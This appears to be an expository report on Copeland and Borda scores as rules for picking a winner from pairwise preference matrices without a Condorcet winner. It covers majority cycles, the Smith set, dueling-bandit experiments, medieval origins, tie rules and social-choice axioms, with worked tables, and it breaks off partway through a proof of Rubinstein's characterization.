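# Copeland and Borda scores as ways to pick a winner from pairwise comparisons when no option beats all others

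## Pairwise comparisons and the missing Condorcet winner

Pairwise preference learning finds the best of several options by repeatedly asking which of two is better. The options can be advertisements, candidates for an office, the ranking functions of a search engine or the answers of a chatbot. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason for working with pairs, which is that people compare two things more reliably than they give a single one a numerical rating.

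An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons, called a Condorcet winner, is an easy choice. But there may be no such option, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Copeland and Borda scores can still be used to choose a winner. An option's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats, and its Borda score is its average chance of beating a rival. The two scores often produce different winners.

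Both scores are computed from the preference matrix, which lists, for each pair of options i and j, the probability p(i,j) that i wins a comparison with j. Every comparison has a winner, so p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. The diagonal entries are set to one half by convention, which leaves K(K − 1)/2 numbers to learn for K options, or 45 for ten. The margin is the distance of p(i,j) from one half. An option that wins 51% of its comparisons with a rival and an option that wins 99% both beat that rival by majority, with margins of 0.01 and 0.49. In practice the probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of comparisons, but it is easier to begin by assuming they are known.

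### Where the probabilities come from

A value of 0.67 can reflect disagreement between people or inconsistency in one person's choices. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They assume that each person has a fixed, strict ranking of all the options. Chance then affects only who is asked, so 0.67 means that two thirds of the people prefer i. At the other extreme, a single judge wavers, and 0.67 is how often that judge picks i when asked the same question repeatedly. Most applications involve both. For example, users of a search engine want different things, and each user clicks somewhat haphazardly.

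McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, find two ideas of voting already present in the Middle Ages. In one, voters have an imperfect view of a single right answer (for a medieval monk, the will of God), and the vote combines their fallible judgments into a better one. In the other, voters have rival interests, and the vote picks somebody whom enough of them can accept. The pairwise matrix alone does not show which situation produced it, but the difference matters when the group's preferences form a cycle. If there is one true order, the cycle is a mistake that more or better judgments could remove, but if people really disagree, it can be an accurate description of the group.

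### Condorcet winners, cycles and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an option i with p(i,j) above one half for every other option j. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. A majority cycle is a circle of options in which each beats the next by majority.

Three voters are enough to make one. Let the first rank the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Each of these rankings is perfectly consistent. Yet the first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The preference matrix, with each entry giving the share of voters who prefer the row to the column, looks like this:

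| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **C** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Whichever option wins, two out of three voters prefer the same other option. The example is symmetric, so the Copeland and Borda scores both produce a three-way tie, and only a lottery or an outside tie-break can separate the options. Most real cycles are asymmetric, so the options' scores can differ.

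Cycles can arise even when there is only one judge. Suppose the quality of each option varies from one trial to the next, and the judge always picks whichever is better in that trial. Option A has quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal chance, B has 1, 6 or 8, and C has 3, 5 or 7. Each pair of options has nine equally likely pairings of qualities. A beats B in five of them, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The three options have the same average quality and the judge never errs, yet collecting more comparisons does not remove the cycle. Mathematicians know this as the puzzle of nontransitive dice.

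If there are no ties and no option beats all the others, the pairwise results must contain a majority cycle. Every option loses to at least one other, so from any starting option we can keep moving to one that beats the current one. Because the list is finite, we must eventually return to an option we have already visited, and the options between the two visits form a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that any cycle, however long, contains a cycle of three among its members, so a search for cycles only has to check triples.

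There can be a Condorcet winner even when some options form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four options. Option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.51, option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.51, and option 3 beats option 1 with probability 0.54, so these three form a cycle. But option 4 beats the other three with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so it is the Condorcet winner. A cycle among weaker options makes it hard to say which option came second, but it doesn't affect the winner.

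The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of options that each beat every option outside the group. It always exists, because the full list qualifies if nothing smaller does. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that option. Without ties, the set can't have exactly two members, because one would beat the other as well as everything outside the set, making it the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that, again without ties, any list of options splits in exactly one way into layers, where each layer is either a single option or a cycle and every option beats all those in the layers below. The top layer is the Smith set, so the Condorcet winner is missing only when that layer is a cycle.

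### How often the winner is missing

The classical calculation assumes that every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. This assumption is known as impartial culture in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. With three options there are six possible rankings, so three voters can cast 216 combinations of ballots. A cycle arises only if the voters hold the three rankings in the example above or the three that produce the opposite cycle. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. The share is 8.7% with 101 voters and approaches 8.77% as the number of voters grows without limit. A Condorcet winner is missing more often when there are more options. In simulations with 25 voters, there was none in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five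 and 47.5% with ten.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for large electorates. Under impartial culture, the population is split exactly evenly on every pair, so each majority depends only on who happened to vote, and such majorities easily form a cycle. Real populations usually lean one way. Researchers found cycles in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests extracted from real ranked ballots. In an online voting service's non-political polls, cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least ten votes but only 1.2% of those with at least 300, roughly as expected if many cycles in small polls are sampling noise.

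Condorcet winners can be much less common in machine comparisons than in elections. Zoghi and colleagues tested whether one can be assumed to exist among search-engine rankers, which are functions that order documents by how well they fit a query. They took 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, each based on a single feature such as PageRank. To compare two rankers, they interleaved the two result lists and counted clicks as votes. The clicks came from a simulated user whose behaviour depended on experts' relevance labels for the documents. They ran 400,000 comparisons for every pair to build a full preference matrix. Then, for each size from 1 to 136, they drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers and counted how many had a Condorcet winner. The share that had one fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

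Larger subsets are less likely to have a Condorcet winner because an option wins a subset only if the subset leaves out every rival that beats it, and a larger subset leaves out fewer options. Sampling noise can explain only part of the result. With 400,000 comparisons, the standard error of each entry is below 0.001, so chance could reverse a near-tie but is very unlikely to reverse a margin of a full percentage point.

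The experiment is weaker in how it simulates users. It used an "informational" click model, which represents a user who wants to learn about several sides of a topic and keeps reading after finding a good document. With the same 136 rankers and either of the two other standard click models, the full matrix has a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that a user who reads further down the list is more exposed to the effect behind the nontransitive dice. The experiment therefore cannot be used to estimate how often other applications lack a Condorcet winner, but it does show that a plausible change in user behavior can remove the winner while the options stay the same.

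In the most general result on long lists, Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three voters and K options, the chance of a majority cycle is at least 1 − a·e^(−bK), where a and b are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as K grows. Each voter must have a strict ranking, drawn independently of the others. The rankings may come from impartial culture or from the less uniform Luce model, in which each option has a positive weight and a voter fills in the ranking from the top, choosing each option from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds, so that no option becomes overwhelmingly better than the rest as the list grows.

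The near-certain cycle does not rule out a Condorcet winner, since it could be among the weak options. But the same paper shows that, under the same conditions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero, though much more slowly. For three voters it shrinks roughly like one over the square root of K, and for an even number of voters roughly like one over K. This remains true even if a minority of the voters hold arbitrary rankings, as long as their choices do not depend on those of the majority.

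These theorems fix the number of voters and let the list of options grow. If the list is fixed and the number of voters grows instead, the conclusion reverses for most Luce models. In a Luce model, the chance that a random voter prefers i to j is i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is above one half exactly when i has the larger weight. If no two weights are equal, majority votes in a large enough electorate will almost surely rank the options by weight, without any cycle. The theorems are therefore a warning for small panels that face long lists, such as a handful of raters comparing hundreds of candidate answers. For a large and varied public, what matters is whether the population itself contains a cycle, and random-ranking models cannot determine that.

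Even a modest chance that no Condorcet winner exists is a problem for an algorithm that assumes one. Zoghi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that stops only after confirming that one option beats every rival may reach no decision even after many comparisons. Each promising option eventually turns out to lose to another, and further comparisons only make that loss more certain. They tested Relative Upper Confidence Bound, which assumes a Condorcet winner, on five of the 136 rankers, chosen so that none existed. Its regret, the total loss from comparing options worse than the target winner (here the Copeland winner), grew in proportion to the number of comparisons. The algorithm kept making poor comparisons at the same rate, which matters when each comparison is a live experiment on a company's users.

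### Origins of the two scores

Both scores are centuries older than the people they are named after. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and missionary, described the Copeland score in a text that Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, date to between 1274 and 1283. Llull's chart lists all 120 pairs of 16 candidates. For each pair, the two candidates leave the hall and the others vote. The winner gets a dot, and the candidate with the most dots is elected. In a tie both get a full dot, whereas the modern score gives each a half. By 1299 Llull had switched to a knockout that needs only 15 votes for 16 candidates, which takes less time but no longer compares every pair. Nicolaus Cusanus, a German churchman, proposed the Borda score in 1433/34 for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. Each elector ranks the candidates and gives one point to the last, two to the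 next, and so on. McLean and colleagues believe that Cusanus knew Llull's 1299 method and deliberately rejected it. Hägele and Pukelsheim also conclude that the system was Cusanus's own, disagreeing with an editor who wrote that he had copied it from Llull. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, reinvented it in 1770 and pointed out that adding up a candidate's votes over all pairwise contests gives the same result as the points. Arthur Copeland independently proposed the score now named after him in a lecture at the University of Michigan in 1951.

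## Computing the two scores from a preference matrix

Each score turns one row of the preference matrix into a single number. For an option i with K − 1 rivals, the Copeland score C(i) and the Borda score B(i) are:

C(i) = (number of rivals j with p(i,j) > 1/2) + 1/2 · (number of rivals j with p(i,j) = 1/2)

B(i) = (sum of p(i,j) over all rivals j) / (K − 1)

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) describes the Borda score as the probability that an option beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random. Similarly, if there are no ties, C(i)/(K − 1) is the probability that option i wins a very long series of comparisons against an opponent drawn the same way, because the option with the majority always wins a long enough series.

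We can also write both scores in terms of margins, counted as positive where i wins and negative where it loses. The Borda score is one half plus the average signed margin. The Copeland score gives one point for each positive margin, however small. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) therefore call the Borda ranking a "soft" version of Copeland's.

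### A five-option example

The table below gives a full preference matrix for five options. Each entry is the probability that the row option beats the column option. The last two columns give each option's two scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.4500 |
| **B** | 0.48 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.6400 |
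| **C** | 0.47 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.4550 |
| **D** | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | 1 | 0.4125 |
| **E** | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | – | 2 | 0.5425 |

In row A, three of the four entries are above one half, so A's Copeland score is 3. The entries add up to 1.80, and dividing by four gives a Borda score of 0.45. Two checks help catch arithmetic errors. Each pair of options contributes exactly one Copeland point, so the Copeland scores must add up to K(K − 1)/2, which is 10 here. And since p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, the Borda scores must average one half.

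A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner and all five options are in the Smith set. The Copeland scores put A first, then B, C and E tied for second, then D last. The Borda order is B, E, C, A, D. The Copeland winner, A, comes fourth by Borda, although it beats the Borda winner, B, head to head.

The signed margins show why. A's margins are +0.02, +0.03, +0.05 and −0.30. They average −0.05 because its three wins add up to only a third of its one loss. B's margins are −0.02, +0.30, +0.30 and −0.02, which average +0.14 because its two losses are much smaller than its two wins.

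The Borda ranking depends mostly on three entries: p(A,E) = 0.20 and the two 0.80s in row B. If A lost to E only narrowly, with p(A,E) = 0.49, A's Borda score would rise to 0.5225 and A would be second. If instead B beat C and D with probability 0.52 each, B's Borda score would drop to 0.50 and E would be the Borda winner. Neither change moves any entry across one half, so the Copeland scores would stay the same.

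Copeland scores have the opposite sensitivity. If p(A,B) fell from 0.52 to 0.49, A would drop to 2 points and B would rise to 3, making B the sole Copeland winner. The same change would move each of their Borda scores by less than 0.01. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that a minimal change to an entry near one half can strongly affect the Copeland order. They describe a version that treats a pair as undecided if its margin is no more than a chosen ε. Each option's score then ranges from the number of rivals it beats by more than ε to that number plus the number of its undecided pairs. With ε = 0.05, all three of A's wins are undecided. A's range is 0 to 3 and B's is 2 to 4, so A no longer leads.

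### Why short lists produce Copeland ties

In a cycle of three options, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so each has a Copeland score of 1, whatever the margins.

Borda usually separates them. Let A beat B by a margin of a, B beat C by b, and C beat A by c. The Borda scores are

B(A) = 1/2 + (a − c)/2, B(B) = 1/2 + (b − a)/2, B(C) = 1/2 + (c − b)/2.

The three Borda scores are equal only if a = b = c, as in the previous section's three-voter example, where every margin is one sixth. Otherwise, the winner is the option whose winning margin exceeds its losing margin by the most. For example, if p(A,B) = 0.60, p(B,C) = 0.75 and p(C,A) = 0.55, the scores are 0.525 for A, 0.575 for B and 0.40 for C. Two options can still tie for first place if these differences are equal. Such ties are unlikely when the probabilities can take any value, but more likely when they come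 from only a handful of voters.

If no pair is tied, Copeland also can't pick a single winner from four options without a Condorcet winner. The four options share six points, and none of them has 3. A sole winner would have 2 and the other three at most 1 each, which adds up to at most five points, so at least two options must tie for first. Without tied pairs, five is the smallest number of options for which Copeland can pick a single winner that isn't a Condorcet winner, and the scores must then be 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, as in the table above.

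Every member of the Smith set beats every option outside it, so all members gain the same number of points from those wins, and only the comparisons between members decide which comes first. If no pair is tied, a Smith set of three or four options therefore always produces a Copeland tie for first place, however many options the full list has.

### Ties between two options

A tie can mean either that a judge cannot choose in a single comparison or that the preference probability for a pair is exactly one half. When a judge is undecided, Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention the practice of giving each option half a point, which in expectation is the same as tossing a coin. This keeps p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1, so both scores can be computed as usual.

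When an entry is exactly one half, Borda averages it with the rest, but Copeland needs a rule for scoring the tie. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, put the possible rules into one family, in which both tied options receive α points and α lies between 0 and 1. They report that half a point is the most common choice in the literature and that zero is less common. Llull's medieval system gave both tied candidates a full point, so it has α = 1.

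The choice can decide the winner. Suppose W beats X and ties with Y and Z, X beats both Y and Z, and Y beats Z:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 1/2 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **X** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Y** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Z** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If a pairwise tie earns α = 0 points, X wins, even though W beats X and loses to nobody. W wins if α = 1, and the two have equal scores if α = 1/2.

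One argument for counting a tie as half a point is that every pair then adds the same amount to the total of all Copeland scores. A decided pair adds 1 and a tied pair adds 2α, a fact used in a proof in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020), and these are equal only when α = 1/2. This value also treats wins and losses symmetrically. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) defines the Copeland score as wins minus losses, which always equals 2C(i) − (K − 1) when a tie counts one half. The two definitions therefore give the same order, with or without ties.

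Many papers avoid the question of how to count ties. Zoghi and colleagues count only the rivals with p(i,j) > 1/2 and assume that no pair is tied, because they consider two complex, highly engineered search rankers unlikely to be indistinguishable. This assumption is reasonable for the true probabilities but less safe for a table of results, since two evenly matched options will split ten comparisons five to five about a quarter of the time. An even number of voters can also divide equally.

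### Borda's points and the other scalings

Borda's observation that points for ranks and pairwise votes give the same result is easy to check. Suppose N voters each rank all K options, and each gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so K − 1 points for first place and none for last. Option i then gets a point from a voter for each rival that the voter places below i. Adding up over the voters, rival j contributes N · p(i,j) points, and i's total is

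N · (sum of p(i,j) over all rivals j) = N · (K − 1) · B(i).

Borda's and Cusanus's versions give one point for last place instead of none, which adds N to every total but doesn't change the order. Le Caillec and colleagues sort the options by average rank, lowest first. This also gives the same order, because option i's average rank is K − (K − 1) · B(i).

A hundred voters, each with a consistent ranking, could produce the five-option table exactly. B would then get 256 points and an average rank of 2.44, while A would get 180 points and an average rank of 3.20.

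The pairwise formula also works for voters whose preferences don't form a ranking. Faliszewski and colleagues describe a man, Bob, who prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each time the better meal is worth a slightly longer wait. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant, because that wait is too long. Bob can't assign points by rank, but his three choices can still go into a preference matrix with everyone else's, and both scores are computed as before.

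Incomplete rankings can also be used. If a voter ranks only the top k of K options, one method listed by Le Caillec and colleagues gives every unranked option the average of the remaining ranks, (k + 1 + K)/2. The pairwise equivalent is to place the unranked options below the ranked ones and count half a win for each option in every unranked pair. Both methods rank the missing options last, but the calculation can't show whether the voter actually had a low opinion of them.

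Some researchers scale the scores differently. Zoghi and colleagues divide the Copeland score by K − 1 to get a number between 0 and 1. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, compute the Borda score by averaging over all K options instead of the K − 1 rivals, counting an option's comparison with itself as one half. In the example, this moves B from 0.64 to 0.612 and A from 0.45 to 0.46. Neither scaling changes the order, but the second multiplies the gaps between Borda scores by (K − 1)/K, which matters if you compare formulas from different papers that depend on those gaps.

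The names are more likely to mislead than the scalings. Shah and Wainwright analyze what they call the "Copeland counting algorithm", which ranks options by the total number of individual comparisons won. If each pair meets 100 times and the results match the probabilities in the table, A wins 180 comparisons and B wins 256, so the algorithm puts B first. This report calls that total a Borda score, and Shah and Wainwright note that their method is a special case of the Borda count. The phrase "number of pairwise wins" can mean either score, depending on whether a win is a single comparison or a majority over a rival.

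### When the two orders must agree

The two scores disagree about A and B in the example only because A beats B even though B does better than A against each of C, D and E. If no pair of options is inconsistent in this way, the two scores cannot contradict each other.

Strong stochastic transitivity rules it out. In the form that Shah and Wainwright use, this condition requires a ranking of the options in which a higher option does at least as well as a lower one against every option. That is, whenever i ranks above j, p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k) for every k, including i and j, with p(j,j) = 1/2. Setting k = j gives p(i,j) ≥ 1/2, so a higher option never loses to a lower one by majority, and there can be no majority cycle.

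Busa-Fekete and colleagues state the condition for three options at a time: if i ranks above j and j above k, then i's margin over k must be at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. For a given ranking, this is the same requirement. If i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time, i has to beat k at least 70% of the time.

The scores agree because both apply a nondecreasing function f to each entry x in an option's row and add up the results. For Borda, f(x) = x, and every option's sum is then divided by K − 1. For Copeland, f(x) is 0 below one half, 1/2 at one half and 1 above it. We can include the diagonal entry because it adds 1/2 to every option's sum under either score, which doesn't affect comparisons. If i ranks above j, then p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k) for every k, and therefore f(p(i,k)) ≥ f(p(j,k)). Summing over k shows that i scores at least as high as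 j under both Copeland and Borda.

If i beats j rather than tying with it, the inequality is strict, because for k = j the two terms are f(p(i,j)) and f(1/2), and both versions of f are larger above 1/2 than at 1/2. So without ties the two scores give exactly the same order, with the Condorcet winner on top. With ties, Copeland may give two options the same score when Borda gives them different scores, but the two methods still can't rank a pair in opposite orders. Suppose i and j tie, i beats k 90% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time. The Copeland scores of i and j are both 1.5, but their Borda scores are 0.70 and 0.55.

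The argument works for any f that doesn't decrease and that increases at one half, so it covers many other ways of weighting margins. Le Caillec and colleagues note that Kemeny's method, which finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes, gives the same answer under strong stochastic transitivity.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case. It gives each option a number u(i) and sets

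p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(i) − u(j)))).

If u(i) > u(j), then u(i) − u(k) > u(j) − u(k) for every k. The logistic function is increasing, so p(i,k) > p(j,k), and strong stochastic transitivity holds with the options ranked by u. As Shah and Wainwright observe, any other strictly increasing link function between the difference in quality and the probability would do equally well. (How to fit such a model to data is a separate question, which comes up later with reward models.)

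So if Copeland and Borda put two options in opposite orders, the matrix cannot have come from a single scale of quality, whatever the numbers u and the common link function. This applies only to the true probabilities, because in a table of estimates the reversal may come from sampling noise in an entry close to one half.

A reversal can also happen without a cycle. Suppose 50 voters rank three options A, B, C, another 5 rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C by 95 to 5, which gives B a Borda score of 0.70, against 0.55 for A. The majorities form the consistent order A, B, C, with Copeland scores of 2, 1 and 0, but the condition on sizes fails because A's margin over C is only 0.05 while B's is 0.45. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction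 for its own quality scores, which it calls merits. They can be used to rank the options under strong transitivity, but may contradict the majorities under weak transitivity, which only requires the majorities to form a consistent order.

This happens because the voters disagree about A. Each group could have a good scale of its own, but A is at the top of one and at the bottom of the other, so no single scale describes the mixture. With the nontransitive dice, a single scale fails instead because one number per option can't capture how its quality varies from trial to trial.

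Busa-Fekete and colleagues list a relaxed version of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the margin of i over k, multiplied by some γ ≥ 1, be at least as large as the margins of i over j and j over k. The voters above satisfy it with γ = 9. For any γ above 1, the Condorcet winner can have a lower Borda score than another option. With γ = 1.1, for example, let A beat B by a margin of 0.004 and C by 0.10, and let B beat C by 0.11. A is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.552 and B's is 0.553.

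However, we can infer very little about the data when both scores pick the same winner. In the four-option example from Liu and colleagues in the previous section, three options form a cycle, so strong stochastic transitivity fails. Option 4 still wins under both scores, with a Copeland score of 3 and a Borda score of 0.52.

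## What each score guarantees: the axioms from social choice theory

Almost any voting rule looks bad on some preference matrix, so we can't tell from single examples which score is better. Social choice theorists therefore study axioms, which are properties that must hold for every possible set of preferences. The table defines seven axioms and shows which ones Copeland and Borda satisfy when the option with the highest score wins.

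| Axiom | Requirement | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | An option that beats every rival by majority always wins. | Yes | No |
| Condorcet loser | An option that loses to every rival by majority never wins. | Yes | Yes |
| Smith set | The winner always belongs to the Smith set. | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | A winner still wins if it does better against some rivals and nothing else changes. | Yes | Yes |
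| Reinforcement | If two groups have winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups merge. | No | Yes |
| Participation | Voters who join and rank i above j cannot change the winner from i to j. | No | Yes |
| Reversal symmetry | If i is the only winner, i does not win once every voter's preferences are turned upside down. | Yes | Yes |

Both scores are monotonic because raising p(i,j) never lowers i's score or raises j's. Reversing all preferences changes a Copeland score from C to K − 1 − C and a Borda score from B to 1 − B, so a sole leader drops to last place.

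Copeland satisfies reversal symmetry only if a tie counts exactly half a point. Suppose a tie earns α points, and i ties with four rivals, each of which has one win, one loss and one tie against the other three. Then i has 4α points and each rival has 1 + 2α, both before and after the reversal. If α is above one half, i is the sole winner both times, which reversal symmetry forbids. Now suppose i beats two rivals and loses to two, and each rival has one win, one loss and two ties in all. Then i has 2 points and each rival has 1 + 2α, so i is the sole winner both times if α is below one half.

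### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner has a Copeland score of K − 1, which no other option can match because each has lost to it. If the Smith set has s members, each member gets K − s points from beating the options outside the set. An outsider beats no member, so it gets at most K − s − 1 points. Every member therefore has a higher Copeland score than every outsider.

Borda guarantees less than Copeland. A Condorcet winner's entries are all above one half, so its Borda score, which is their average, is too. The Borda scores of all options average one half, so a Condorcet winner can never come last. Similarly, a Condorcet loser scores below one half and can never come first. If a Smith set leaves out at least one option, the Borda scores of its members also average more than one half, because their comparisons with each other average exactly one half and they win all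 their comparisons with options outside the set.

*The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) notes that a Condorcet winner can come next to last under Borda, and a Condorcet loser can come second. For example, suppose A beats B, C and D with probability 0.51 each, B and C tie, and both always beat D. A is the Condorcet winner but comes third, because the Borda scores are 0.663 for B and C, 0.51 for A and 0.163 for D.

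The Borda winner can even lie outside the Smith set. In the matrix below, A, B and C form a cycle, and each of them beats both D and E. Each of these wins has probability 0.51, while D beats E with probability 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.5050 |
| **B** | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.5050 |
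| **C** | 0.51 | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.5050 |
| **D** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1 | 0.6175 |
| **E** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0 | 0.3675 |

D wins by Borda although it loses to A, B and C. Its lead comes entirely from the comparisons with E. Without E, D would score 0.49 and A, B and C would score 0.503 each.

If the matrix comes from people with consistent rankings, E must come directly after D on every ballot. Everyone ranks D above E, so the 51% who rank A above D also rank A above E. Since only 51% rank A above E in total, nobody ranks A between D and E, and the same is true of B and C. E may well be a slightly worse copy of D, a problem discussed in a later section on lists of options. We can't infer E's position this way if the comparisons come from a single wavering judge.

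### Two majority steps to every rival

Suppose no pair is tied. When a Copeland winner i loses to some rival j, there is always a third option k such that i beats k and k beats j. Otherwise, j would beat i and every option that i beats, which would give j at least one more win than i, so i couldn't have the highest Copeland score. If ties are possible, the same argument shows that there is a k such that i beats or ties with k, and k beats or ties with j.

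In the five-option example from the previous section, the Copeland winner A loses to E, but A beats D and D beats E. The Borda winner B loses to A, and the shortest chain of wins from B to A takes three steps, through C and E. In the matrix above, no chain of wins leads from the Borda winner D to A, because D beats only E and E beats nobody.

This guarantee means little on long lists, because most options are likely to have the same property. Suppose a coin toss decides every pair. Then i fails to reach j within two steps only if j beats i, which has probability 1/2, and none of the other K − 2 options both loses to i and beats j, which has probability (3/4)^(K−2). With 50 options, the chance that at least one of the 2,450 ordered pairs fails is at most about 1 in 800.

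### Why no points system always elects the Condorcet winner

Borda belongs to a family called scoring rules, which give each option a fixed number of points for each rank on a ballot. Plurality voting, another scoring rule, gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest. Merlin credits Condorcet with pointing out that no set of points always elects the Condorcet winner.

Seventeen voters are enough to show this:

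| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose 17 voters rank three options, and A beats B by 9 to 8 and C by 10 to 7, so A is the Condorcet winner. A has 6 first places, 7 second places and 4 third places, while B has 8, 6 and 3. If the ranks are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, B's total minus A's is 2s₁ − s₂ − s₃. With only one voter, that voter's favorite is the Condorcet winner, so a scoring rule that always picks the Condorcet winner must give more points for first place than for any other. This makes the difference positive, so B finishes ahead of A. The same argument works with more options if all 17 voters rank the added ones at the bottom.

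*Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) reports that, among scoring rules, Borda agrees with the majority in the largest share of possible profiles, where a profile is a full set of ballots.

Borda is also the only simple scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. Any other rule sometimes gives options different totals even though every pair is tied. Plurality, for example, does so with one ballot each for ABC, CBA, ACB and BCA, where A has two first places and the others have one each. If we double these ballots and add one more BCA, A loses to both rivals by 5 to 4 but still wins the plurality vote, with 4 first places against 3 for B and 2 for C. The same construction works for every other simple scoring rule except Borda. It starts with a set of ballots where all pairs tie but one option leads, copies them enough times that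 one more ballot can't erase the lead, and then adds a ballot that ranks the leader last.

### Merging groups and adding voters

If two groups have the same Condorcet winner, so does the merged group, because two majorities for the same option add up to a majority. A Condorcet rule (one that always elects the Condorcet winner) can therefore violate reinforcement only if at least one of the groups has no Condorcet winner.

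Every Condorcet rule violates reinforcement. Let the first group have six voters, two each with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so that the majorities form a symmetric cycle. Suppose the rule includes A among the winners. The second group has two voters with ACB and one with CAB, so A is its Condorcet winner. Reinforcement then requires A to be the only winner among all nine voters. But C now beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet rule must elect C. If the rule had chosen B or C in the first group, we could relabel the options in the second group and get the same contradiction.

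Borda gives A 11 points, C 10 and B 6. Supporters of Borda would say the first six voters cancel out, so the other three should decide, and they prefer A to C by 2 to 1. Supporters of Condorcet would say five of the nine voters prefer C to A, and this majority counts whether or not some of them belong to a symmetric group. Most of the disagreement over reinforcement is about whether a perfect cycle contains any information.

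Copeland also fails participation, because voters can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. With six voters, two ranking the options ABCD, two ABDC, one BCDA and one BDCA, A beats each rival by 4 to 2 and wins. Four more voters then join, two with CDAB and two with DCAB. A still beats B but now loses to C and D by 6 to 4, while B beats both C and D by 6 to 4, and C and D tie. The Copeland scores are 2 for B, 1.5 each for C and D, and 1 for A, so the new voters have changed the winner from their third choice, A, to their last choice, B.

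Under Borda, the same four voters change the winner from B to A. Before they vote, B leads A by 14 points to 12. Afterwards, A has 16 points, C and D have 15 each, and B has 14. Anyone who ranks i above j adds more to i's Borda total than to j's, so new voters who all prefer i to j can't help j overtake i. With four or more options, every Condorcet rule fails participation for some electorate.

### Theorems that single out Copeland

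A characterization theorem shows that only one rule satisfies a particular small set of axioms. Chebotarev and Shamis survey more than forty such theorems for scoring methods.

Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1980 that, for tournaments, only the Copeland ranking satisfies all three of the following axioms. A tournament records the winner of each comparison, without ties or margins. Neutrality means the names of the options don't matter. Strong monotonicity means an option that wins an extra comparison never falls in the ranking, and moves ahead of any option it was tied with. Independence means the ranking of a and b doesn't depend on results between two other options.

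Suppose a and b have equally many wins and a beats b. Among the other options that exactly one of them beats, if a beats m, then b must beat m + 1 to make up for its loss to a. By independence, we can change results between other options without affecting how a and b compare. We can therefore place a, b and these 2m + 1 options around a circle so that each beats the next m + 1 clockwise, with b m + 1 positions after a. Each remaining option either beats both a and b or loses to both, and we give every option in the circle the same result against it.

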